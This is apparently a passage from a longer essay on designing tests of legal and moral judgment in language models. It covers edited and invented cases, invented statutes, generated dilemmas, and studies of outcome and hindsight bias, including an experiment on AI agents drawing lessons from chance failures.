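Changing the rule doesn't always change the right answer. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), a study of whether models use the legal authorities they cite, keeps the facts fixed and replaces the authority. In human rights cases, for example, it may replace one article of the European Convention with another. The same facts can violate both articles, so an unchanged verdict may be correct. The study therefore treats the cases where the right answer changes with the authority as its cleaner evidence.

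Human reactions don't settle what the answer should be either. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tests models with changes of context known to reverse people's moral judgments. These include changes in how a scenario presents its outcome, and a person who changes a verdict for that reason may be showing outcome bias.

### Edits that give the answer away

An edited file can contradict itself. If the joints are at 75°F but the engineers still warn about the cold, a model may side with the engineers or treat the temperature as a typing error. Its answer would then stay the same, and the tester could mistake this for recall. The tester has to rewrite everything that depends on the altered fact, then have someone who doesn't know about the edit check the file for anything strange. It also helps to say, as Spamann and Klöhn did, that the case is fictitious but resembles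 a real one, though this may encourage a model to look for the original.

Some edits make a case too easy. A theft case with the added sentence "he honestly believed the bicycle was his" almost announces that the defendant is innocent. Cutting evidence can leave a clue as well, because the weaker case is also the shorter one. Wang and colleagues controlled for length in a second set of cases with four versions of each:

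- the full facts
- a shortened account that still contains enough to establish the charge
- an account that lacks something essential
- the accusation alone, with no supporting facts

A model that acquits whenever the text is short will wrongly acquit in the second version.

When a case is famous, the model may also recognize that it has been edited. For example, it may recall that the Challenger launch was a mistake, detect that the temperature has been changed, and infer that the right answer must have changed too. This requires no judgment about O-rings, but it gets every edited case right if every edit in the test changes the right answer.

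The usual scores don't necessarily catch this. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, define two measures for edited legal cases:

- invariance = the share of irrelevant edits after which the answer stays the same
- change alignment = the share of decisive edits after which the answer changes

Change alignment counts any change in the model's answer, including one from a correct charge to a wrong one. Chen and colleagues partly make up for this by also checking whether the model picks the right statute. A model that reverses its answer whenever it detects an edit would score 100% on change alignment and 0% on invariance. The irrelevant edits therefore expose such a model, provided they are as noticeable as the decisive ones. Changing the satellite's name in a footnote, for example, is much less noticeable than changing the temperature throughout the file.

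The tester can also make edits that strengthen the case for the original verdict, such as lowering the temperature to 10°F, or add a second edit that cancels the first. For example, the edited file could put the joints at 75°F but also show serious leaks on every earlier flight above 70°F. Given that record, the right answer is still not to launch, but a model that reacts only to the change in temperature will answer "launch".

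### Facts that matter without deciding the case

A verdict can be right to stay the same when the facts change, because many relevant facts are not enough to reverse a decision. Neither war-crimes precedent was enough. The phrase "specifically directed" appears in Vasiljević in a discussion of something else. Šainović rejected the requirement outright, but the defence could answer that the defendant in that case had been present at the crime scene and had helped members of his own army. A judge could decline to follow either decision and give a respectable reason. The federal judges' apparent indifference to precedent may therefore have been sound, and the students and GPT-4o may have given a weak precedent too much weight.

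Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, tested this by adding a stronger precedent. They gave the appeal to 48 Chinese judges, whose supreme court forbids them to cite most earlier decisions. Of the judges given a precedent slightly against the defendant, 14% overturned the conviction, compared with 18% of those given one slightly in his favour and 60% of those given one strongly in his favour. A test with only the two weak precedents would have suggested that these judges ignored precedent. The result calls for some caution because only about 16 judges saw each precedent, and the later study of 299 judges, which also used a strong precedent and included China, has "No Precedent Effects" in its title.

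Asking the model for a probability or a degree of confidence can reveal effects too small to change its verdict. If a model is 95% confident that the conviction should stand, and a weak contrary precedent lowers this to 80%, it has responded to the precedent without changing its verdict. If the test records only "uphold" or "overturn", this model looks the same as one that ignored the precedent. A stated confidence may not accurately reflect what influenced the model, so it is better to check it against how often the verdict changes over repeated runs.

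Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found the opposite problem. In 37.9% of their dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after superficial edits but changed when the same conflict was told from a different point of view. These changes may be reasonable, because a story told by the person at fault can imply regret or concealment that a neutral account doesn't, and a careful reader might respond to that.

### How much a good advocate can change

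Arguments are harder to classify than facts, because a court should change its mind in response to a good argument, but the result shouldn't depend on which side could afford the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026) studied this problem in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*. They chose 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, reasoning that a dissent indicates a question with no uncontroversial answer. Models that differ in how convincingly they usually argue wrote submissions for each side, and other models acted as judges. The researchers kept the facts of each case the same and varied the advocates.

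Suppose a model decides for the tenant in 70% of runs when the tenant has the stronger advocate, and in 40% when the advocates swap sides. The 30-point difference measures how much the choice of advocates matters, and it can be calculated without knowing who should have won. The model's general preference for tenants or landlords largely cancels out. Suttle and Lillis also change the order of the arguments, since a model may favour whichever it reads first or last.

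The difference doesn't show whether the model was gullible, because a stronger advocate may write more smoothly or may find a statute that the weaker one missed, and a judge ought to respond to the statute. Suttle and Lillis therefore examine legal content and rhetorical form separately, and compare the models' reactions with human experts' ratings of the arguments. A tester could also have one writer rewrite both sides' submissions in the same plain style without adding or removing any legal point. Any influence the stronger advocate still had would then come mostly from the content.

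Being hard to persuade isn't necessarily a virtue either. Suttle and Lillis suggest that models may be less persuadable on American questions because they have learned more American law and have firmer grounds for an answer. That would be reasonable, but a model that had memorized the outcome of an American appeal would be just as hard to persuade. Comparing how easily a model is persuaded on American appeals decided before and after its training cutoff would help distinguish these explanations.

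## Inventing cases and rules the model cannot have seen

An edited case still contains traces of the original, and a model may respond to them. A tester can avoid this by inventing the whole case. Nobody has ruled on an invented case or written about it, so the model has no outcome to recall and no accepted view to repeat. If the tester also invents the rule, the right answer follows logically from that rule, and the tester doesn't have to guess how a court would have decided.

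### How testers build a case

The usual procedure starts with the answer and ends with the story:

1. Write the rule.
2. List the facts on which the rule depends, and choose a value for each.
3. Work out the answer from those values.
4. Write a story containing the facts, or have a language model write it, without giving away the answer.
5. Check that the story contains the intended facts and no others that matter.
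6. Change one fact at a time and work out each new answer.

Take a made-up statute about an imaginary thing called a drenlow:

- **Clause 1.** Anyone who keeps a drenlow within 100 metres of a school must fence it.
- **Clause 2.** Anyone who breaks clause 1 must pay for any injury the drenlow causes.
- **Exception.** Clause 2 does not apply if the keeper had warned the injured person in writing.

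Mara keeps a drenlow, and it injures Tom. She must pay if the drenlow was near a school, it had no fence, and Tom had no written warning.

| Distance from school | Fence | Warning to Tom | Must Mara pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | No | None | Yes |
| 140 m | No | None | No |
| 60 m | Yes | None | No |
| 60 m | No | Written | No |
| 60 m | No | Spoken only | Yes |

The three conditions (near or far, fenced or not, warned in writing or not) make eight combinations, and Mara has to pay in only one of them. A model that always answered "no" would be right seven times out of eight. The tester therefore needs to add "yes" cases, varying the names and irrelevant details, until there are as many "yes" answers as "no" answers.

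Even this small statute has gaps. If Mara put up a sign that Tom never read, the statute doesn't settle whether she warned him in writing. A tester has to leave such facts out or add a definition. If Tom is six years old and couldn't read Mara's letter, the statute clearly lets her off, but many people would call that unjust.

Many tests invent only the facts and use real law. Their cases look more like the ones lawyers handle, but a model may answer from its memory of the law and ignore the text in the prompt.

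### Statutes made of nonsense words

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, ran into this problem when they asked a 2022 version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to apply the American tax code to imaginary taxpayers. The test had 100 questions, each with two possible answers. GPT-3's best score was 71%, on a prompt that included the relevant section of the code. On the same kind of prompt without the section, it scored between 38% and 49%, but its explanations still cited the tax code from memory, sometimes wrongly. When the researchers showed it the nine sections used in the test, it named eight of them exactly. They knew of no way to tell how much this knowledge affected its score, so they wrote a program that invents statutes.

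In one of these statutes, a "rolang" is any soultratessly or any parkinse. A soultratessly is any oxideney or chastiles, and a parkinse is any portle or frestes. Alexis is a portle, which is a kind of parkinse, so the subsection defining "soultratessly" doesn't apply to Alexis, but GPT-3 answered that it did. The program can make a statute wider, with more kinds under each term, or deeper, with more layers of definitions.

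| Kinds per term | Layers | Accuracy with no examples | Accuracy with two worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 78% | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 70% | 98% |
| 4 | 2 | 69% | 97% |
| 2 | 3 | 75% | 87% |
| 3 | 3 | 75% | 81% |

The correct answer to half the questions was "no", but GPT-3 often answered "yes". It wrongly applied a provision in 2,204 of the 2,272 errors that Blair-Stanek and colleagues counted on questions with nonsense words. If the same proportion held for the simplest statutes, GPT-3 answered "yes" to about two in five of the "no" questions even there. One of the two worked examples always had the answer "no", so the examples may have corrected GPT-3's tendency to say "yes" as much as they taught any reasoning. GPT-3 did about equally well when the program wrote the same definitions as plain sentences, so the layout of the statutes was not the difficulty.

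These scores are too old to be a guide to current models. The method is less dated, because the program can produce new statutes for every test. But its statutes consist entirely of definitions, with no exceptions or ambiguity, so even the law of drenlows is more demanding in that respect.

### Precedents in place of clauses

A tester can also invent earlier decisions and have the model follow them. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues did this with credit card applications in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025). They listed ten factors, five in an applicant's favour and five against, and had a language model write a scenario for each combination. The prompt told it not to reuse the wording of the factors or mention a decision. A model then read each scenario and extracted its factors. The researchers kept a scenario only if these matched the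 combination it was based on, and allowed up to ten attempts. This check catches most scenarios that add or drop a fact, although a model that both writes and checks could make the same mistake twice.

The answers came from a formal method in which an earlier case counts only if the new applicant has all of its factors, and a more specific case overrides a more general one. Suppose the bank rejected someone with a limited credit history. It approved someone else who had a limited credit history and insufficient income but also long, steady employment. A new applicant has a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank. Only the first case applies, so the answer is to reject. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues found that language models could handle a few factors but had trouble as the number grew.

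Some expected answers in such a test may be logical but silly. For example, the method rejects an applicant with a limited credit history, steady employment and no problem with income, because the approved case involved insufficient income and so doesn't apply. It would approve the same person if their income were insufficient. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues point out that the method ignores whether a factor is good or bad. A model that used common sense and approved this applicant would therefore be marked wrong.

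### Moral dilemmas from a template

Moral dilemmas usually come without a rule, but a tester can still control their structure. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, had GPT-4 fill in a template with a person, an action, a good result and a harm. They varied three features that philosophers and psychologists consider important:

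- whether the harm is a means to the good result or a side effect of it
- whether the harm would have happened anyway
- whether the person causes the harm or fails to prevent it

That gives eight versions of each story, or 400 from 50 stories. In one version of a story, an architect named Noor can renovate a park, which means closing it for a while and disappointing the residents. In another, the city would have closed the park anyway.

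A hundred people rated versions of ten stories. They found an action less acceptable when the harm was avoidable and when it was a means. GPT-4 and Claude 2 showed the same pattern. Fränken and colleagues had also expected people to judge causing harm more severely than allowing it, but found no clear effect. (The interval they print excludes zero in the opposite direction.)

When GPT-4 wrote the stories, it often confused means with side effects, so people had to supervise that step. The story about Noor's park may contain an error they missed. It says the residents lose their park "as a means to" improving it, but their disappointment doesn't help improve the park and looks like a side effect. The phrase also labels the feature that the model is supposed to detect. Because the model's answers are compared with people's ratings, a model that agrees with people may share their mistakes.

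*Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) adds new handwritten dilemmas to a psychological test from the 1970s. The test-taker reads a dilemma and ranks the four most important of twelve considerations. Considerations that count as principled under Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development earn 4, 3, 2 or 1 points according to rank, and the total is multiplied by ten. If only the first and third choices are principled, the score is 10 × (4 + 2) = 60. Random ranking averages about 31, and GPT-4 averaged 55.7, which is typical of graduate students.

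The researchers used five published dilemmas and four of their own. If the models had been relying on memory of the published ones, they should have done worse on the new ones, but no such pattern appeared. Most models did well on a new dilemma about whether to skip a friend's wedding to fix a software bug, and all did badly on two of the published ones. GPT-4 did badly on a new one about Rajesh, a teacher who can rent a home in a vegetarian neighbourhood only by hiding that he eats meat. But nine dilemmas are too few to separate the effect of novelty from that of subject. Critics also say that Kohlberg's theory favours individualistic cultures, which makes it a questionable standard for scoring answers about Rajesh.

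Language models can now write hundreds of dilemmas. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) used 600, written by three models. The prompt asked for conflicting interests, a neutral tone and several plausible options, with no obviously correct answer. Such dilemmas are good for their original purpose, checking whether a model's opinion is stable, but they don't provide an answer key for testing moral judgment.

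A logic program can at least check that a dilemma is a real one. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had a language model express each situation (P) and its two competing duties (D₁ and D₂) as logical statements. The program then checked three conditions:

- P and D₁ can both hold
- P and D₂ can both hold
- P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all hold

A dilemma that passes the check has no compromise that satisfies both duties, at least as the language model encoded it. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The dilemmas came from classic literature, including *Les Misérables*, so the originals were probably in the models' training data, but the same check would work on invented stories.

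### A car accident between two states

The best-known comparison of AI and human judges on invented facts uses real law. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a case that Klerman and Spamann had written for 61 federal judges. In the case, as summarised in Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, someone gives a friend a lift and the friend is hurt in a crash.

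The crash involves Kansas and Nebraska, and the judge has to decide which state's law applies. A judge in Wyoming follows the older rule and applies the law of the place where the accident happened. A judge in South Dakota follows an open-ended standard and applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann created eight versions of the case by varying the court, the state where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic.

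GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did.

The judges' score of 52% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, but they may not have been guessing. Spamann and Klerman's 2023 summary of the experiment reports that judges who were supposed to apply the modern standard tended to follow the place-of-accident rule instead. A judge who used that rule everywhere would be right in Wyoming and wrong in South Dakota, and would score about 50%. A judge who always chose the law that fully compensated the injured passenger would also score about 50%. Klerman and Spamann's 2021 draft reports that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap on damages.

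The eight versions on which GPT-5 scored perfectly also contain only four different legal problems, because sympathy makes no difference to the correct answer. Running each version many times shows that GPT-5 is reliable on those four, but gives little evidence about the rest of the law.

GPT-5's training data may also have included the case. The draft appeared in January 2021, more than four years before GPT-5's release, and any full account of the experiment has to explain which result the law required. Unlike the published results of the war-crimes appeal, this study could have supplied the right answers. Other models made errors, which is weak evidence that training on the study wasn't enough to produce those answers. A better check would be to write a new accident case, involving different states whose laws differ in another way, and see whether GPT-5 still makes no errors.

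### Law or justice, as instructed

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested what models do when following a rule seems unfair in a particular case. They ran six experiments with short invented cases, collected about 50,000 decisions, and compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

The human participants balanced law against justice, but the models largely ignored justice when the prompt said to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when it said to decide by justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict a judge's decision, made them somewhat less rigid. They were still far more rigid than people, and their answers varied much less.

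It is hard to blame a model for ignoring justice when it was told to follow the law. A judge who considers fairness despite such an instruction may be wise or may just be disobeying. But the result shows that "formalist" is a poor description of a model's character, since one line in the prompt can reverse that tendency. The models don't seem to try to weigh law and justice together.

Related work on contracts gives a better reason for concern. According to *AI and the Law*, a summary of Katz's research, people sometimes give up their rights or share a loss when the other party suffers real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared losses, and it treated strict enforcement as legally and morally right.

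Katz and Zamir also found that giving models precedents had little effect, whereas precedent strongly affected GPT-4o in the war-crimes appeal. These findings may be compatible, because the precedent in that appeal was the main evidence of what the law was. If a short invented case already states the rule, a precedent that repeats it adds nothing. Both studies are also limited by their small number of stories, since even 50,000 decisions about six situations are evidence about only those six.

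### Whether perfect rule-following is good judging

*The Law of Conservation of Judgment* (Surden, 2024) traces the appeal of a machine that always follows the law back at least to Jeremy Bentham. It describes the strongest form of this ideal as a system of laws that a machine could apply without bias or human judgment. The practical argument is that people should be able to rely on published rules, and that a passenger's compensation shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case.

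*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares 123 retired judges with GPT, Gemini and Claude on two fictional criminal cases. Every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, and the paper concludes that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

That conclusion depends on treating the average as the right sentence. Suppose the judges average 40 months and typically miss that figure by 10. A model that always gives 46 months misses it by only 6, so it counts as more accurate than a typical judge, even if the just sentence would have been 25 months. The study calls the average a conservative benchmark and concedes that nobody knows the correct sentence. It does establish that the models would benefit defendants by making their sentences depend less on which judge they happen to get.

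Posner took the other side in an April 2026 lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, arguing that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leaves out much of what influences judges. When a case could go either way, he would rather have a human decide, so that people can argue about the decision.

However, the car accident case is poor evidence that human judges are wise. If they had been bending the law to reach a fair result, we would expect them to favor a more sympathetic party, and Klerman and Spamann found no sign of that. Applying the old rule where the new standard governs looks more like habit. The preference for full compensation could be a considered view of what injured people deserve, but it could also be the kind of bias that critics have long predicted open-ended standards would allow, and an observer could not tell which.

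Consistency is poor evidence of wisdom in models, too. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small model to produce arguments that it rated highly. After training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on ambiguous dilemmas 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy in matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

Models can also be consistent and still disagree with each other. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment with 158,388 decisions on whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity comes along. GPT-5 advised breaking it 100% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Some legal scholars regard a contract as an option to perform or pay, and others think that deliberate breach wrongs the other party. Each model's advice in effect follows one of these views,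 but its consistency doesn't show that the view is right.

A tester can learn something about balancing without settling this debate. The tester can write three versions of the case in which a written warning excuses Mara. Tom is an adult who read the warning in the first, a six-year-old in the second, and a six-year-old who Mara knew couldn't read in the third. People will disagree about when a judge should depart from the statute, but hardly anyone thinks the case for doing so gets weaker from one version to the next. The tester can then add a clause that lets the court ignore the exception where it would be unjust. A model that understands its role should ignore the exception more often with that clause than without it. Testing changes like these reveals more than reading a well-written opinion, because persuasive legal writing doesn't show that a principled process produced it, as *Generative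 Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues.

### When an invented case is not new

Once an invented case is published, later models may have seen it in training. Blair-Stanek and colleagues could say that GPT-3 had definitely never seen their statutes, but their paper prints several of them, and Tanmay and colleagues print all four of their new dilemmas. Testers can keep their cases private, although they still have to send them to the company whose model they are testing. It is safer to publish the program that generates the cases and make fresh ones for each test. If a model does better on the published cases than on fresh ones from the same program, the difference is a rough measure of contamination.

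Even invented words may appear in a model's training data. For *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers generated names from the letter patterns of real ones and removed any that matched existing words. They say they still can't guarantee that the names are absent from the training data, because they can't inspect it.

An invented name that happens to match a real one matters much less than a familiar plot. The drenlow statute resembles ordinary law about dangerous animals, in which fences and warnings tend to help the owner. A model could get most of the table right from that resemblance, much as it might side with the worried technician in a business-school case. To check, the tester can reverse the exception, so that Mara has to pay only if she *had* warned Tom in writing. The reversed law is strange but clear, so if the model does much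 worse on it, its earlier score came partly from the statute's resemblance to ordinary law. Redefining knights as liars revealed a similar reliance on the familiar in the logic puzzles.

### The work the tester has already done

Someone who invents a case has to decide which facts matter, and the finished story usually reveals what they chose. Mara's case mentions distance, a fence and a warning because the statute depends on them. The Challenger flight's paperwork, by contrast, left out the O-ring problem. A model that handles every drenlow correctly has not shown that it would have noticed that omission. Testers can make invented cases less tidy by hiding the relevant facts in a long file, or by leaving out a fact the rule requires and seeing whether the model asks for it. Tests that grade a model's reasons measure more directly whether it notices such things.

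When an invented rule determines the answer, the test doesn't show whether the model can choose the right rule. Suppose one invented statute puts the burden of proof on a rocket's makers and another puts it on the objectors. A model could apply both correctly without knowing which one NASA should have used. A tester could ask the model which statute is better for crewed flights, but the answer would no longer follow from the rules, so the tester would again need expert opinion to grade it.

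## Changing the outcome while keeping the decision the same

An invented statute can supply the right answer to an invented case, but it doesn't show whether a model would judge a real decision fairly after learning its outcome. A tester can check this without an answer key by writing three versions of one account of a decision, with a good ending, a bad ending and no ending. A model reads each version in a separate conversation and rates how sound the decision was at the time. The decision-maker knew the same things in all three versions, so the rating should not change.

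This design tests normative judgment more directly than the others do, because the model has to answer the normative question itself. People who disagree about the decision can still agree that luck should not change the verdict.

### Hindsight and outcome bias in people

In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. People who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average. People who were told that the British had won gave it about 57%. Each group that was told a different outcome also rated that outcome as more likely than the uninformed group did. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was.

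Outcome bias means rating a decision by how it turned out, even when the decision-maker had the same information. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a doctor who went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants rated the decision as better when the patient lived than when the patient died, although the stated risk was the same.

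The two biases can lead to the same harsh verdict. Someone who hears of the death may decide that the danger was obvious and blame the doctor for missing it (hindsight bias), or accept the 8% and blame the doctor anyway (outcome bias). But a harsh verdict isn't always biased. *BAIT* (2026), a test for biased writing in news, defines a text as showing hindsight bias only if it makes the outcome seem to have been obvious beforehand. An article can report that a policy's critics proved right, provided it also reports that opinion was divided at the time.

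How much hindsight bias an experiment finds depends on what participants are asked. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports that people's memories of their expectations shifted towards the real outcome, but their ratings of how foreseeable and inevitable it was went down.

Telling people to ignore an outcome they know doesn't reliably work. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people judged the probability of known outcomes twice, once as if they didn't know them and once using what they knew. Two weeks later they judged again as if they didn't know. Those who had made the hindsight judgment last in the first session gave the real outcome an average probability of 63%, compared with 54% for the others. Telling a language model to ignore everything after a cutoff date has a similar weakness.

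Hindsight matters in negligence cases because a court has to decide whether the harm was foreseeable. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city should have paid for a precaution against flooding. About three-quarters of those who did not know what happened thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who learned that a flood had followed called the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016) found that hindsight also affects professional judges, whom they had assess negligence with and without knowledge of the damage. American courts generally refuse to second-guess company directors who made an informed decision in good faith, partly because they distrust their ability to judge a business risk after it has gone wrong.

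### Writing the versions

The ending should be the only difference between the versions. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) show how to produce such pairs in bulk. They wrote two nearly identical templates for each bias, had a language model fill each shared gap once, and used that text in both templates.

Finding an account that doesn't already lean towards one ending is harder. *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) gave groups of doctors the same case with three endings: a suicide, a homicide or no incident. But the case was based on a published homicide investigation, and whoever wrote that report had reason to pick out the warning signs.

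Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much a medical account written after the fact can reveal about the diagnosis. Four language models chose a patient's diagnosis from 50 groups. They were right 25.4% of the time when they read what the emergency department had recorded on arrival and the patient's earlier medical history, 39.7% when they read a summary of the kind that benchmarks use, and 45.3% when they read the history in the discharge notes. Deleting the names of diagnoses did not narrow the gap. Some of the extra accuracy is legitimate, because the arrival records lacked the patient's own account of the illness, which a doctor at the bedside would have heard. Still, a tester who takes a case from an accident report and changes only the stated outcome may leave many clues to the original outcome in the text.

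The tester also needs a bad decision to set beside the good one. A model that rates every decision 5 out of 7 shows no outcome bias, but it isn't judging anything. These invented ratings show what a fuller test would reveal:

| Decision | Good ending | No ending | Bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6.0 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Unsound | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

outcome shift = (mean rating after a good ending) − (mean rating after a bad ending)

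Changing the outcome shifts the model's rating by 1.8 points for the sound decision and 1.6 for the unsound one. Without an ending, the model rates the sound decision 3.2 points higher, so it can tell the two apart, but the outcome affects its ratings about half as much as the quality of the decision does. The column with no ending shows that most of the shift comes from bad outcomes lowering the ratings, not from good outcomes raising them.

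Even if the model rates the decisions very differently and its ratings don't change with the outcome, someone still has to judge which decision was sound. Swapping the outcome shows only that the model's standard doesn't depend on how a decision turned out.

### Models that were harsher than people

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) ran an outcome swap on four models from that year in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*. They illustrate the problem with two friends who drive home equally drunk. John hits a pedestrian and Paul gets home safely, and people often judge John more harshly.

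The experiment repeated one that Kneer and Skoczeń had run on people. Each model first read a case without an ending and estimated the probability of harm. It was then told whether harm had followed, and rated six things: how likely the harm had been, how much reason the person had to expect it, recklessness, negligence, blame and deserved punishment.

Almeida and colleagues measured the effect of the ending with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. The largest effect in people was 0.83. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 showed effects on all six ratings, ranging from 1.43 to 5.97. Gemini Pro showed clear effects only on the two ratings of probability, but just 28 of its 100 responses were usable.

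Those figures exaggerate how much more biased the models were. The models' answers varied less than people's, with an average standard deviation of 0.88 against 1.62, which raises d even if the ratings move by the same amount. With the models' average standard deviation, the largest human effect would be about 1.5 (0.83 × 1.62 / 0.88). That is large enough to account for the smallest of the models' effects but far too small to account for the largest.

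In another version, each model saw both endings together before giving its ratings. People's ratings then differed much less between the endings, and so did GPT-4's. It gave a 50% probability of harm for both endings in all 99 usable responses, and its ratings of recklessness and negligence no longer differed significantly. Llama 2 mostly became more sensitive to the ending. Claude 2.1 did both, depending on the rating:

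| Effect of the ending on Claude 2.1 (d) | Endings shown separately | Endings shown together |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to expect harm | 5.97 | 1.76 |
| Recklessness | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 4.47 | 6.37 |
| Punishment | 2.86 | 5.62 |

Showing a model each ending in a separate conversation is a better test than showing both together. Seeing both makes the purpose of the test obvious, so a model can give matching answers and still be swayed when it sees only one ending, as it would in ordinary use.

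The bottom two rows can also be read differently. Many legal systems punish a drunk driver who injures somebody more than one who gets home safely, and some philosophers think this is right. A model that recommends a harsher sentence for John is therefore not necessarily making a mistake. Calling John more negligent than Paul is much harder to defend, because negligence depends on what each could have foreseen when he got into the car. A tester should therefore ask whether the decision was sound separately from asking about blame and punishment.

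All four models are long out of date. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 newer models. They classed 44% of the findings as expired and another 34% as weakened. The result of Almeida and colleagues may also have expired or weakened, so the experiment would need to be rerun before the result could be cited as a fact about current models.

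*Hindsight Bias in Clinical Temporal Reasoning* (Matsuura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied models that could see a patient's later data. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports that the models' judgments shifted in a way that suggests hindsight when they saw the complete timeline. Whether such a shift is a mistake depends on the question. Later test results are excellent evidence of what illness the patient had, but they have no bearing on what a doctor should have concluded before the tests came back.

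### Lessons from Luck

Nakayashiki's own experiment is the most careful recent one, though it doesn't collect verdicts. It concerns AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Some agents write a lesson after each task and read it before the next. If a good choice fails because of bad luck, the agent may write that it should choose differently next time.

Nakayashiki wrote 256 small scenarios, each with a recurring task such as sending invoices and two tools that could do it. A log gave each tool's record. In one sample scenario, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. The experiment then went as follows:

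1. A scripted agent used either the better tool (a good decision) or the worse one (a bad decision).
2. Nakayashiki assigned the outcome, a success or a passing error that revealed nothing new about the tool.
3. A model read the account of that run and wrote a lesson from it.
4. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the result of the last run and one note, and chose which tool to use first in the next run.

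The note was usually a lesson, but in one control condition it was a true, irrelevant fact about the work. Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before the run, in which eleven models gave 90,084 answers on October 9, 2026.

Models that read a lesson written after a chance failure of the better tool chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. The rate was 0.4% both for models that read the irrelevant note and for models that read a lesson written after a success. All the models had the same log, which still favoured the better tool by a wide margin.

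The main measure also allows for what the models did after a success, when they chose the worse tool 0.1% of the time with either the lesson or the irrelevant note:

(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

The models varied widely around the average. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance. For the last two columns, Nakayashiki changed the instructions for writing the lesson. One change told the model to judge the decision by what was known before the outcome. The other replaced separate instructions for successes and failures with a single neutral instruction, which let the model say that nothing needed to change.

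| Model | Lesson from the failure | Irrelevant note | Told to judge the decision | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
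| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rate averaged 7.5% across all eleven models with the advice to judge the decision and 3.1% with the neutral instruction. Neither change had much effect on Mistral Large 4.

Choosing the worse tool was arguably reasonable in some scenarios. In half of them, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, so the last failure had no bearing on the next run. The effect was 4.2 points in those scenarios and 18.1 points in the other half, where the log left this out. Switching is harder to justify when the log includes the statement, but most of the overall effect comes from the scenarios without it, where a sensible person who had just seen a tool fail might suspect that it was still broken.

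Lucky successes did almost no harm. After the worse tool happened to succeed, models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. The instructions may explain why good and bad luck had different effects. Nakayashiki took them from ReasoningBank, an existing system for agents. Its instruction for failures is to "reflect and think why the trajectory failed", which presupposes that something in the run was at fault.

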